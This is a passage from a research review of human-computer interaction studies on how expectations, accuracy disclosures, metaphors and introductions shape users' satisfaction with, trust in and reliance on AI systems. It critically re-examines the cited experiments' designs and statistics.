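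The sessions also give a reason to be careful about when a display appears. Most clinicians did not want to see the tool's prediction until they had formed their own view, because they worried that it would influence them. One clinician saw that the tool was right about the first patient, looked at its predictions for the second patient before making a diagnosis, and misdiagnosed that patient. The good first experience may have raised this clinician's expectations too far. However, this is a single case, and it shows harm to the diagnosis rather than to satisfaction, which Wang and colleagues do not report for any of the clinicians.

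Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, came closest to creating unmet expectations. After eight interviews about how self-driving cars work, they put 16 people in a driving simulator in which the car twice did something puzzling. It slowed down in a forest because a deer was standing behind a tree, and it stopped at a green light because an emergency vehicle might cross the junction. Participants counted the people in a video while they rode, since passengers in a self-driving car might be busy with something else.

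After each event, Wiegand and colleagues asked what had happened, showed an explanation on a screen, and asked again. They graded the answers for what psychologists call situation awareness, meaning whether people had noticed what was there, understood why the car reacted, and could predict what might have followed. Scores rose significantly after people saw the explanation, which is not very surprising because it showed them the objects the car had detected and where those objects might move next. No group answered twice without seeing the explanation.

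The car behaved unexpectedly but not badly, since braking for a hidden deer is arguably better driving than a passenger would expect. Wiegand and colleagues also note that non-experts overrate self-driving cars, and quote one who thought that such a car can "foresee dangers". However, they did not compare people with high and low expectations. They did not measure satisfaction either, and mention it only once, when citing another researcher's suggestion to use it for judging explanations.

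None of the three papers therefore reports testing whether people are less satisfied when a system fails to meet their expectations, so the citations do not establish the claim. They do not count against it either, since a study that never measured satisfaction can't show that it stayed the same. Evidence for the claim has to come from other studies. The 2019 email assistant experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, which gave most users less accuracy than they expected, is an obvious candidate, but Desmond and colleagues do not cite it.

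## Do people who expect more of an AI system end up less satisfied?

People who expect more of an AI system sometimes end up less satisfied, but the experimental results conflict. In the best-known experiment, people rated a travel-booking agent higher if the researchers had compared it to a toddler than if they had compared it to a trained professional. In a 2026 experiment with real chatbots, however, people who had read a flattering description of their chatbot still rated it higher after using it. Most of these experiments measured usability, usefulness or willingness to continue rather than satisfaction itself, so their results are indirect evidence.

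### A toddler that books flights

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, by Khadpe and colleagues (2020), reports three experiments. In the first, 140 people planned a holiday by text chat with what they believed was an AI agent. They had to compare trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and choose a hotel and two flights.

Khadpe and colleagues ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people play the part of the agent. They hired five customer-support workers, who replied in a neutral tone and looked up hotels and flights in a small database. If a participant asked about anything outside the database, the workers said they did not have that information. The workers did not know how the researchers had described the agent to each participant, so every group got much the same service.

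Before the chat, participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person. The researchers chose these metaphors using a psychological theory that people judge others mainly by competence and warmth. A fifth group saw no metaphor.

| | High warmth | Low warmth |
|---|---|---|
| High competence | Trained professional travel assistant | Shrewd travel executive |
| Low competence | Toddler | Inexperienced teenager |

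Khadpe and colleagues had participants rate the agent's usability before and after the chat. For example, participants said how frustrating they expected the agent to be, and later how frustrating it had been. After the chat, they also rated how willing they were to keep using the agent and to cooperate with it. The researchers never asked whether the agent had met expectations, to avoid prompting a comparison.

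| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the agent | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain these results as a contrast effect, in which people judge the same gaps in knowledge more harshly when the system is described as a professional than when it is described as a toddler.

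However, the average ratings don't show disappointment in any group. Even people who saw a high-competence metaphor found the agent about 0.5 points more usable than they had expected, compared with 1.6 points for the low-competence groups. Because the agent exceeded expectations on average in both cases, the experiment can't show what happens when an agent falls short, and Khadpe and colleagues recommend that future studies make the agent less competent.

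Their second experiment tested five metaphors of increasing competence on groups of about 20 people. Willingness to keep using the agent was 4.42 for the toddler metaphor, 3.55 for the "young student", 3.45 for the "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The toddler metaphor scored significantly higher than those three, but no other differences were significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from one extreme metaphor that few companies would use for a travel agent, so it is unclear whether a realistic but modest description would help.

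The second experiment also roughly tests the effect of overselling. People who had seen no metaphor judged afterwards that the agent was about as competent as a recent graduate. By that standard, only the "trained professional" metaphor oversold the agent, and it scored just 0.10 points lower than "recent graduate". With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why did warmth work differently?

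People who expected a warm agent were more willing to cooperate with it afterwards (4.23 against 3.85). They also wrote more (101 words against 82) and chatted for about four minutes longer. But expecting warmth had no significant effect on willingness to keep using the agent.

Khadpe and colleagues see some support here for assimilation, but the warmth ratings fit it less well. Ratings from people who expected a warm agent went from 3.53 to 3.64, while ratings from those who expected a cold one rose from 2.71 to 3.50. The final ratings did not differ significantly. People who expected a cold agent were pleased to find it warmer, but this did not make them keener to cooperate.

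A simpler explanation is that people behave differently towards an agent they expect to be friendly. Khadpe and colleagues noticed that these participants asked more questions and explored more of what the agent could do. Their longer, more sociable conversations may have made them more inclined to help it. The competence metaphors could have less of this effect, because the agent either found a hotel with a spa or didn't.

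### Would anyone try the toddler?

In the third experiment, 80 people each read one of the four original descriptions and, without using the agent, said how likely they were to try it and use it long-term. The description of a trained professional scored 3.35 out of 5, the shrewd executive 2.55, the toddler 1.63 and the inexperienced teenager 1.38.

The toddler metaphor would therefore put many people off using the agent, even though people who had used the agent responded well to it. Participants in the earlier experiments had no such choice, because the researchers were paying them to chat with it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, attracting people with a competent description and lowering their expectations once the conversation starts, for instance by having the agent introduce itself as a trainee.

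They also argue that publicity may set real chatbots up for failure. Fifty people rated descriptions of five chatbots, including Microsoft's Xiaoice and Tay, and placed their competence between that of a recent graduate and a trained professional. But Xiaoice gained millions of users while Microsoft shut Tay down, and similar promises of competence can't explain the difference. Tay's description did seem much colder to the raters.

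### Chatbots under false names

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether a description still matters after people have used a real chatbot. They gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A landing page gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of participants, described a better model than they got for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

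Participants then used the chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Before these tasks, the oversold group rated the chatbot's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group rated it 4.79. Afterwards, the oversold group's ratings fell and the undersold group's rose, but a gap remained. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use followed the same pattern.

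This looks like assimilation, and the study's design probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. Nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so the oversold group used weaker models on average, yet still gave higher ratings. Morabito and colleagues warn that overselling may reduce satisfaction after people start using a product, but their results don't show this, at least within one session.

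According to the paper, participants took the first survey before seeing the landing page. In that order, the descriptions could not have caused the initial gap in perceived intelligence. The results make more sense if the survey came after the landing page, since a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0009). But the order needs confirming, because groups that differ by chance at first also tend to move closer together later.

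The descriptions also changed how people worked. When inventing phrases, oversold users sent more and shorter messages, many of them bare commands, and submitted text closer to the chatbot's own wording. Undersold users contributed more of their own ideas. But the quality of the finished work depended on the actual model and not significantly on the description.

Promising people AI support can also raise their expectations without changing their later ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary mouse. Each student did the task three times, twice with supposed AI support. When students thought AI would help, their expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their speed, accuracy and workload ratings hardly changed.

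Students used the same mouse in all three conditions. Usability ratings were 83 out of 100 for the plain mouse, 83 with supposed "predictive AI" and 73 with AI that supposedly read the student's body signals. The drop to 73 was not significant in the test best suited to the data, and it might have come from having to rest the other hand on a fake sensor in that condition rather than from disappointment. In interviews, many students described the AI versions as smoother or faster, and one liked not having to make "such large hand movements".

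### What if the chatbot performs badly?

Several experiments vary both what users are led to expect of a system and how well it performs, so researchers can study real disappointment. Many of them draw on expectancy violations theory, which began as an account of human conversation. It holds that unexpected behaviour attracts attention, so surprise should strengthen the effect of both good and bad behaviour.

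In *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021) had 175 people chat with a skilled or unskilled chatbot, telling some that it was a chatbot and others that it was a human. Those told it was a human expected more of it. According to *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction?* (2021), a summary from the Bauer College of Business, expectations affected evaluations more strongly when they were violated than when they were met, and low expectations seemed to soften the effect of poor performance.

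Telling people that a chatbot is human raises their expectations, but those who see through the claim may also feel deceived and rate the chatbot lower for that reason. A claim about expertise partly avoids this problem. In *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024) labelled an emotional support chatbot as either an expert or a non-expert and had it give either responsive or generic replies. When the replies were generic, people rated the "expert" lower than the "non-expert" and felt less understood by it. Responsive replies improved ratings with either label.

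An older experiment by Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016), *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, found no such effect when people made decisions with a computer character. A character that did worse than people expected produced no worse outcomes than one they had expected to be bad.

Lew and Walther (2023) also found limited support for the theory in simulated shopping chats. People found quick, responsive partners more credible, whether human or chatbot. The results better fit the idea that people learn a script for how such a conversation should go and judge both kinds of partner by it.

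Unexpected behaviour can also be unwelcome even when it isn't a performance failure. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), people imagined asking an AI representative for help, for example with an online order. For some of them, the representative first made small talk about the flu season, which backfired. The researchers measured satisfaction, but they varied the AI's behaviour rather than people's expectations of it.

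### Disappointment with voice assistants

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, mostly Apple's Siri, in late 2014 and early 2015. These assistants were far less capable than current AI, but the interviews cover how people respond to failures in daily life, which the experiments do not.

Most people gave up on a task after the assistant failed at it two to six times. They kept the assistant for simple jobs such as setting reminders and checking the weather. One user said she had given hers the benefit of the doubt before concluding, "you're always going to be rubbish". People often responded to failures by using the assistant less, which a satisfaction rating from the remaining users could easily miss.

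The assistant's built-in jokes made the problem worse by suggesting an understanding that it did not have. Nearly everyone had started by playing with the assistant and finding these jokes. One user was surprised that it "nailed the jokes" but struggled to understand her. Users of Google Now, which had less personality, treated it as a voice-controlled search engine and had more accurate expectations.

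People with technical knowledge expected less and were more forgiving. This fits the contrast account, but they also knew which commands to try and tended to blame the software for failures, while less technical users often blamed themselves. Either difference could have affected their patience, regardless of their expectations.

One man in Luger and Sellen's study doesn't fit the pattern. He had bought an iPhone specifically for Siri, hoping it would help his clients with physical and mental health problems, and he was among the most forgiving users, but he also had a strong reason to make the assistant work. Luger and Sellen recruited only regular users, so their study leaves out people who had been disappointed enough to stop.

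### What can two answers in one questionnaire show?

Surveys reach more people than interviews, and many ask on the same form whether a system met people's expectations and how satisfied they are. A correlation near zero between the answers would count against the theory that meeting expectations makes people satisfied. A strong correlation can help a company find unhappy users, but it can't show that the theory is true.

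Suppose both answers reflect a user's general impression of a chatbot, G, plus unrelated noise:

confirmation = G + e1

satisfaction = G + e2

If G and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the answers is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even though confirmation has no effect on satisfaction in this example. Lowering people's expectations would leave their satisfaction unchanged, although the survey results would seem to support doing so.

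Morabito and colleagues found correlations of almost exactly this size. After each task, people said whether the chatbot had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The average answer correlated at 0.47 with the change in how useful and easy to use they found the chatbot, and at 0.50 with the change in how intelligent they thought it was. The quality of their work correlated with these changes at only −0.01 and 0.11.

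Using changes in ratings removes some differences between people, such as a habit of giving everything high marks, but a pleasant session could still have made all of a person's answers more positive. The near-zero result for quality is also limited evidence against an effect, because the measure was noisy enough to hide much of one. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30, which was also how well the humans agreed with one another.

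Surveys may also measure different things depending on how they word their questions about expectations. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, asked people after a conversation whether the support "was exactly what I expected". Someone who expected useless advice and got it should agree with that statement, but would disagree that the chatbot was better than expected.

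More accurate expectations don't necessarily make users more satisfied either. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), showing people more of how an AI search agent worked stabilised how much it violated their expectations but lowered their satisfaction.

### The survey of American drivers

Zhang, Yang and Robert (2020), in *Expectations and Trust in Automated Vehicles*, asked 443 US drivers what they expected of self-driving cars. The drivers then watched four videos of a car driving normally or aggressively in sun or snow, and after each one rated the car's performance and their trust in it. The survey did not measure satisfaction.

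Using polynomial regression, Zhang and colleagues got the following result, with E for expectation and P for perceived performance:

trust = 4.060 − 0.069·E + 0.451·P − 0.032·E² + 0.026·E·P + 0.018·P²

If the scores were centred, as is usual with this method, then around the centre of the scales each extra point of expectation went with about 0.07 less trust, and each extra point of perceived performance went with 0.45 more. High expectations seemed to reduce trust, but how well people thought the car drove mattered over six times as much.

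Zhang and colleagues conclude that trust was highest when performance exceeded expectations, and put the best ratio at about 4 to 1. That number is the slope of a line describing the shape of the fitted surface. Trust does not peak at that ratio; in the fitted equation, it keeps rising with perceived performance across the whole scale. The survey also did not assign expectations at random, so it can't show that they affected trust.

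### When do high expectations hurt?

The experiments that change people's expectations point in different directions:

| Experiment | What raised expectations | Effect after use |
|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | A metaphor implying competence | Lower ratings of a good agent |
| Khadpe and colleagues | A metaphor implying warmth | More willingness to cooperate |
| Morabito and colleagues | The name and scores of a better model | Higher ratings |
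| Von Felten and colleagues | A promise of AI support | No reliable change |
| Rheu and colleagues | An "expert" label | Lower ratings if replies were generic |

The size of the gap between expectations and performance may explain part of this. A chatbot that claims expertise and then gives generic replies obviously falls short, whereas someone using GPT-4 under the name GPT-5 may hardly notice a difference. A chatbot described as a toddler exceeds expectations just as obviously when it books flights, and the toddler was the only metaphor in its series that clearly stood out. This fits assimilation-contrast theory, in which people overlook small gaps and exaggerate large ones. The mouse result fits less well, since expectations rose by two points out of seven with no clear effect on ratings. Perhaps people are so familiar with mice that a label doesn't change how one feels to use.

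The descriptions also differ in how believable they remain during use. Users cannot keep thinking of an agent as a toddler once it has compared hotels in three cities. But a leading chatbot's name and test scores are real evidence of its ability, so a user who gets a weak joke from it can reasonably blame the prompt. Some of what looks like assimilation may therefore be sensible, because one short session is little evidence against a strong reputation.

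That reputation should matter less as people gain experience. Morabito and colleagues saw the gap between their groups narrow over just three tasks, and none of the experiments in the table followed people beyond a single session. The voice-assistant users had at least a month to form an opinion, and they often stopped trying after a few failures.

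## Can preparing people for errors before first use protect satisfaction?

Preparing people for errors can make them more willing to use an unreliable AI system, but the evidence that it makes them more satisfied is weak. The main test is the email assistant study by Kocielnik and colleagues. Earlier researchers had mostly changed people's expectations with selected reviews or slanted descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues thought such deception would fail once people used a product regularly and saw how well it worked, so they designed three short introductions that a real product could show before first use.

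### The gauge, the examples and the slider

The assistant ran in a copy of Outlook's web inbox. Clicking a highlighted meeting request opened a shortcut to the calendar with the date and time filled in. When the assistant missed a request, users had to enter the meeting by hand.

Each introduction used a different source of expectations. The accuracy gauge showed people directly that the assistant was right half the time, with a half-filled green dial, the figure 50% and a line of text.

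The worked examples showed people roughly how the assistant made decisions. A table listed four sentences, from an obvious meeting request to one that probably wasn't a request, with times, places and invitation phrases in blue. The assistant's verdict appeared beside each sentence. The third verdict was arguably wrong, so people could see that the assistant made mistakes without reading a number.

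The control slider substituted for first-hand experience. People could drag it left for fewer highlights, with a warning that the assistant might miss some requests, or right for more highlights, with a warning about false ones. In the main experiment the slider apparently had no effect on the assistant, because Kocielnik and colleagues had fixed its mistakes in advance and assigned people to a version at random. The slider only gave people a feeling of control, an approach the researchers took from a 2018 study of placebo settings. A company that copied this exactly would be deceiving its users, so a real product would need a slider that works.

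### Did people believe the gauge?

In the first study, 150 people on an internal crowdsourcing platform tried the assistant on four emails and estimated its accuracy, then saw one or more of the introductions and estimated it again. Kocielnik and colleagues asked what had been on the page and removed the 34 people who answered wrongly, leaving 116. Removing them is reasonable for testing whether the designs work on people who read them. But they were almost a quarter of the people paid to look at an introduction, and a real product can't exclude such users.

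People who had seen the gauge expected about 68% accuracy on average (6.77 on a scale from 0 to 10), compared with 79% (7.92) among those who hadn't. The difference was significant, but people who saw the gauge still expected about 18 percentage points more than the 50% accuracy they had just read about. The four practice emails may have given them a better impression of the assistant than the number did.

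The comparison also slightly overstates the gauge's effect. Everyone who didn't see the gauge saw the worked examples, and their average estimate rose from 7.38 to 7.92, while the gauge group's average fell from 7.66 to 6.77. Kocielnik and colleagues don't report whether the rise was significant. If it was real, showing people examples that a system mostly gets right may raise their expectations of it.

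The other two introductions had their intended effects. On seven-point scales, people who saw the examples felt they understood the assistant better (5.90 against 5.44), and people who saw the slider felt more in control (5.62 against 4.67). The gauge slightly reduced the feeling of control, from 5.49 to 4.96, perhaps because it made people aware of errors they could do nothing about.

### Two assistants that are both right half the time

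In their second study, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the kind of error mattered. They used the two versions of the assistant that were each right on 10 of 20 emails. One version mostly raised false alarms, and the other mostly missed requests.

Accuracy can't distinguish them, but two other measures can. Precision is the share of highlighted emails that really contain a request, and recall is the share of real requests that the assistant highlights:

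precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

| | False-alarm version | Missed-request version |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (requests highlighted) | 5 | 5 |
| True negatives (other emails left alone) | 5 | 5 |
| False positives | 8 | 2 |
| False negatives | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Precision | 5/13 = 38.5% | 5/7 = 71.4% |
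| Recall | 5/7 = 71.4% | 5/13 = 38.5% |

Kocielnik and colleagues found that people preferred the version that raised false alarms to the one that missed requests. After handling the 20 emails, people judged the false-alarm version to be about 71% accurate and the other about 58% accurate. Acceptance was also higher for the false-alarm version (5.65 against 5.12 out of 7). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly believe that false positives annoy people more than misses do, since users can see them.

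The likely reason is that users can dismiss a wrong highlight at a glance, whereas a missed request means reading the email closely and entering the meeting by hand. Similarly, according to *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, a 2015 survey by Kay and colleagues found that people judging four hypothetical applications gave more weight to recall than to precision, though by different amounts.

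The versions also differed in how many genuine meeting requests they included. Adding the true positives and false negatives in the table gives 7 in the false-alarm version and 13 in the missed-request version. People with the missed-request version therefore had almost twice as many meetings to schedule, and had to enter eight of them by hand instead of two. Some of their dissatisfaction may have come from this extra work.

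People had expected both versions to be about 75% accurate, and both fell 25 points short of that. But the false-alarm version seemed to them only about 5 points short, while the missed-request version seemed about 17 points short, so only the missed-request version disappointed them much. A designer therefore can't predict from measured accuracy alone how disappointed users will be.

### Were prepared users happier?

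Kocielnik and colleagues recruited 400 people for the second study and kept 325 after attention checks. Each person used one of the two versions after seeing no introduction, one introduction or a combination.

Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted that an introduction would raise acceptance and satisfaction. Across both versions, it didn't reliably do so. Acceptance was 5.40 among the 119 people who saw an introduction and 5.25 among the 44 who saw none. They then looked at the two versions separately.

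| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Missed requests, no introduction (23 people) | Missed requests, one introduction (58) | False alarms, no introduction (21) | False alarms, one introduction (61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance before use | 5.38 | 5.52 | 6.07 | 5.66 |
| Acceptance after use | 4.56 | 5.23 | 6.02 | 5.57 |
| Satisfaction after use | 3.86 | 4.43 | 5.85 | 5.52 |

In the missed-request version, acceptance fell by about 0.8 points among unprepared people and 0.3 among prepared ones. Acceptance after use differed significantly between the two groups. In the false-alarm version, acceptance hardly changed in either group, and preparation did not improve it.

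Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that preparation helps when a system would otherwise disappoint people and makes no difference when it wouldn't. This is plausible and fits assimilation-contrast theory, in which only large gaps between expectation and experience lower ratings. But they divided the data after the overall comparison had failed to show an effect, so the conclusion needs to be tested in a study designed to look for this difference.

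The satisfaction result is shakier. Kocielnik and colleagues report a t-test with 163 degrees of freedom and p = 0.05. In a standard test of two separate groups, the degrees of freedom equal the number of people minus two, which for groups of 23 and 58 is 79. A figure of 163 would need 165 people. The averages and standard deviations in the paper give a standard error of about 0.43 for the difference, so

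t = (4.43 − 3.86) / 0.43 ≈ 1.3

With 79 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of roughly 0.3 points to a gain of 1.4. Unless one of these numbers is a misprint, the improvement in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. The same check on acceptance gives t ≈ 2.1 and p ≈ 0.04, which agrees with the published result.

Kocielnik and colleagues also left out the half of the sample who had seen a combination of introductions. These people's acceptance ratings had differed from the others' before they saw any introduction, so simply comparing ratings afterwards would have been unfair. Analyzing how much each person's rating changed, as the paper does elsewhere, might have kept them in. Without them, the study can't show whether a gauge with a slider works better than either alone.

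### Why did the slider do best?

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared each introduction with none. Among people whose assistant missed requests, acceptance fell by 0.81 points with no introduction, 0.29 with the gauge and 0.17 with the slider. The slider's effect was clearly significant, the gauge's was borderline, and the examples had no significant effect. With only 16 to 24 people per introduction, the experiment couldn't show that any introduction was better than another.

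The slider's success complicates the idea that preparation works by lowering expectations. In the first study, the gauge lowered expected accuracy and the slider made people feel in control. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't report whether the slider also made people expect less, and in the second study they didn't ask about expectations between the introduction and the task. People may have forgiven the assistant because they felt partly responsible for how it behaved.

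*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive classification mistakes, overstates this result. It cites the email experiment as showing that satisfaction stays constant at low accuracy if users can control the system. But Kocielnik and colleagues measured satisfaction only after use, so they couldn't tell whether it stayed constant, and they report the slider's separate effect only for acceptance.

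The introduction at least took people only 15 seconds on average, and it didn't significantly change how accurately or quickly they handled their emails. But the type of error the system tended to make seems to have mattered more. Among unprepared users, satisfaction was about two points higher with the false-alarm version, compared with a possible gain of 0.57 from an introduction. Even allowing for the difference in workload, a team that can adjust its detection threshold should probably try that first.

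### Does disclosing a low accuracy make people more careful?

A company may have a good reason to disclose a system's accuracy even if disclosure doesn't improve satisfaction. The lie-detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested whether disclosure stops people from following bad advice. The 545 participants read transcripts of an old television game show in which three contestants each claim to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was telling the truth, then saw the AI's guess and could switch to it.

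The AI was right on one, two or three of five transcripts. Half of the participants learned this before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI, accuracy hidden | Switched to the AI, accuracy disclosed | Change from people's own accuracy, hidden | Change from people's own accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
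| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

Disclosure made people significantly less likely to switch to the two weaker advisors. It hardly changed how often they switched to the best one, whose accuracy was about what people had expected. Still, people who knew their AI was right only one time in five, which is worse than guessing among three contestants, adopted its answer on 14% of the transcripts.

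Disclosing the AI's accuracy clearly changed how much people relied on it, but the benefit for their own accuracy is less clear than the last two columns suggest. With the weakest advisor, people finished with 26% of their answers right if its accuracy was hidden and 25% if it was disclosed. The change looks better with disclosure because that group started with fewer correct answers, although the starting difference wasn't significant. The researchers didn't measure satisfaction.

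Participants in this experiment got an unusually accurate warning, because the disclosed figure was the AI's exact accuracy on the five transcripts they saw. A real product can only give a figure from earlier tests, which may not match the accuracy a user experiences.

### When the stated figure turns out to be wrong

In the first experiment in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin and colleagues had 1,994 people predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Before starting, some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, they learned that the model had been right on 80% of them.

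Before this feedback, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or missing. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and 1.4% after it. The feedback was based on only 20 cases but removed most of the effect of the stated accuracy, which was based on 500, so people gave the feedback more weight than it deserved.

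In a second experiment with 757 people, Yin and colleagues varied the accuracy that people observed. When the model was right on all of the first 20 dates, people still followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%. When it was right on only 55% of them, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. A third experiment with 1,042 people compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap still had an effect after people had observed 55% accuracy. A company's first claim can therefore influence people even after they have seen evidence against it, though less than before.

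People didn't necessarily trust a model less when it fell short of its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, people who had read 90% or 95% and then learned that the model scored 80% followed it slightly more afterwards. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model on their own, so the feedback showed nearly everyone that the model had outperformed them. The exception was a model described as 90% accurate that scored 55%. Even people who had done worse than this model didn't follow it significantly more afterwards.

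Expectation-confirmation theory would predict disappointment in the first case, but it is a theory of satisfaction, and these experiments measured trust and reliance. People may judge an AI system by whether it does better than they could, as well as by what they were promised. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task on their own before they use a model. This could be useful preparation, but the researchers didn't compare people who had tried the task first with people who hadn't.

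A model's stated accuracy can still influence people when each prediction comes with a confidence score. In Rechkemmer and Yin's follow-up, people saw both for a model that would score 55%. Before feedback, those told the model was 90% accurate switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often than those told it was 60% accurate.

A low stated accuracy can even raise trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that people trusted a machine's predictions more if they saw any statement of its accuracy, even one of only 50%, which is no better than chance when the only options are "genuine" and "deceptive". Perhaps a precise number makes a system seem well tested. When the researchers also explained the accuracy as a frequency, the effect of the 50% figure almost disappeared. However, *Why is 'Chicago'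 deceptive?* (2020), a study of tutorials for a similar task, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement didn't significantly increase trust.

This may be relevant to the email gauge, which used a percentage and a dial. Telling users "It will get about 10 of your next 20 emails wrong" might have lowered their expectations further, but Kocielnik and colleagues didn't test a version like that.

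### Warning people where a system fails

People who see only an overall accuracy figure know to expect errors but not where to look for them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about an AI's particular weaknesses. They recruited 225 people to identify birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. A third worked alone, a third had an AI, and a third had the AI with warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

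The AI was unreliable on specific kinds of case, such as very short reviews or two similar woodpeckers. These made up 10 of each person's 30 cases, and the warnings appeared beside these cases during the task. Everyone with an AI had read that it was 90% accurate, but it was actually 73% accurate.

On the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and warnings did significantly better than people working alone. They didn't on satellite images, probably because people were already right about 90% of the time without help. The warnings didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with the same AI without them.

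The warnings helped most directly with one pair of woodpeckers. People who had the AI without warnings did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings prevented this. In the review task, most of the improvement came from the 20 reviews without a warning, where people relied on the AI more. Warnings on some cases may have suggested that the AI could be trusted on the others. People did no better on the reviews with warnings, even though the AI was right on only 20% of them and choosing the opposite of its two-way answer would have been right 80% of the time.

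Cabrera and colleagues expected people to like the AI more if it came with warnings, but ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use it again did not differ significantly between people who saw the warnings and people who saw only the AI. Both groups rated the AI favourably, despite the 17-point gap between its promised and actual accuracy. No group was told the AI's actual overall accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether a lower promise would have raised or lowered those ratings. But it does show that information can improve people's use of an AI without making them like it more.

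### Letting people train a pretend system

Preparation can also raise expectations, and some researchers want it to. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021) worried that people might avoid useful AI because they think badly of it in advance. They asked 35 people to label photographs for four imaginary driving assistants. For one assistant, people only picked out pictures containing a given item, such as a stop sign. For another, they chose what was important in each picture, named it and drew a box around it.

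Drawing boxes, the most demanding kind of labelling, had the best results. Of the participants, 51% said they would trust that assistant most in a self-driving car. Compared with an assistant that others had supposedly trained, it raised comfort by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and belief in the car's abilities by 0.09. When people named items without drawing boxes, comfort rose by 0.02 and belief in the car's abilities fell by 0.02.

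None of the assistants drove a car or identified anything, so nobody saw one make a mistake. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that mock training could help people develop accurate ideas of how an AI works, but they measured whether people's opinions improved, not whether they became more accurate. If a real assistant then performed poorly, the training might have increased people's disappointment. It might also have reduced it, since people in Cardozo's pen experiment judged a product more kindly after making an effort to get it. The study can't show which would happen because it ended before anyone used an assistant.

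Involvement has the opposite effect when it draws attention to errors. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system's mistakes trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not its accuracy changed over the rounds. A company that asks new users to help train its product should expect them to notice its mistakes.

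### What do newer studies add?

Research on preparing people for errors has since shifted mostly to reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the findings on accuracy information, uncertainty displays and introductory materials as mixed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) tested telling ordinary users about a model's limitations, and describes this work as a first step towards finding out whether such information helps people judge how far to trust AI.

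Even a blunt warning about a chatbot's errors may not be enough to protect people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some people learned that a language model had argued for a false position in four rounds in a row. In the next round, it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer and 21% of those who were very confident, though the second figure was not significantly above chance. Without feedback, models persuaded 44% of very confident people. Information about past errors therefore seems to protect people best when they already have a firm view, which is when they are less likely to need an AI's help.

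These studies don't show whether an honest introduction reduces goodwill toward a good product. In the chatbot experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who read an overly modest description gave lower ratings than people who read a flattering one. An accurate description of a weak system might also lower ratings, or it might prevent a larger drop later.

None of them repeats the email experiment with satisfaction as the outcome. A replication would need many more people than the original, in which Kocielnik and colleagues had 23 unprepared users and 58 prepared ones. If the true gain in satisfaction is 0.57 points and ratings vary as much as they did in 2019, researchers would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

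## Do explanations help when a system surprises its user?

Explaining a surprising result can limit the loss of trust, but explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system that had seemed to work well, or make a wrong result more persuasive. Most of the evidence concerns trust or perceived accuracy rather than satisfaction. A large 2026 experiment that measured satisfaction found that explanations helped when a chatbot occasionally refused to answer, but not when it refused often.

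### How an explanation could help or harm

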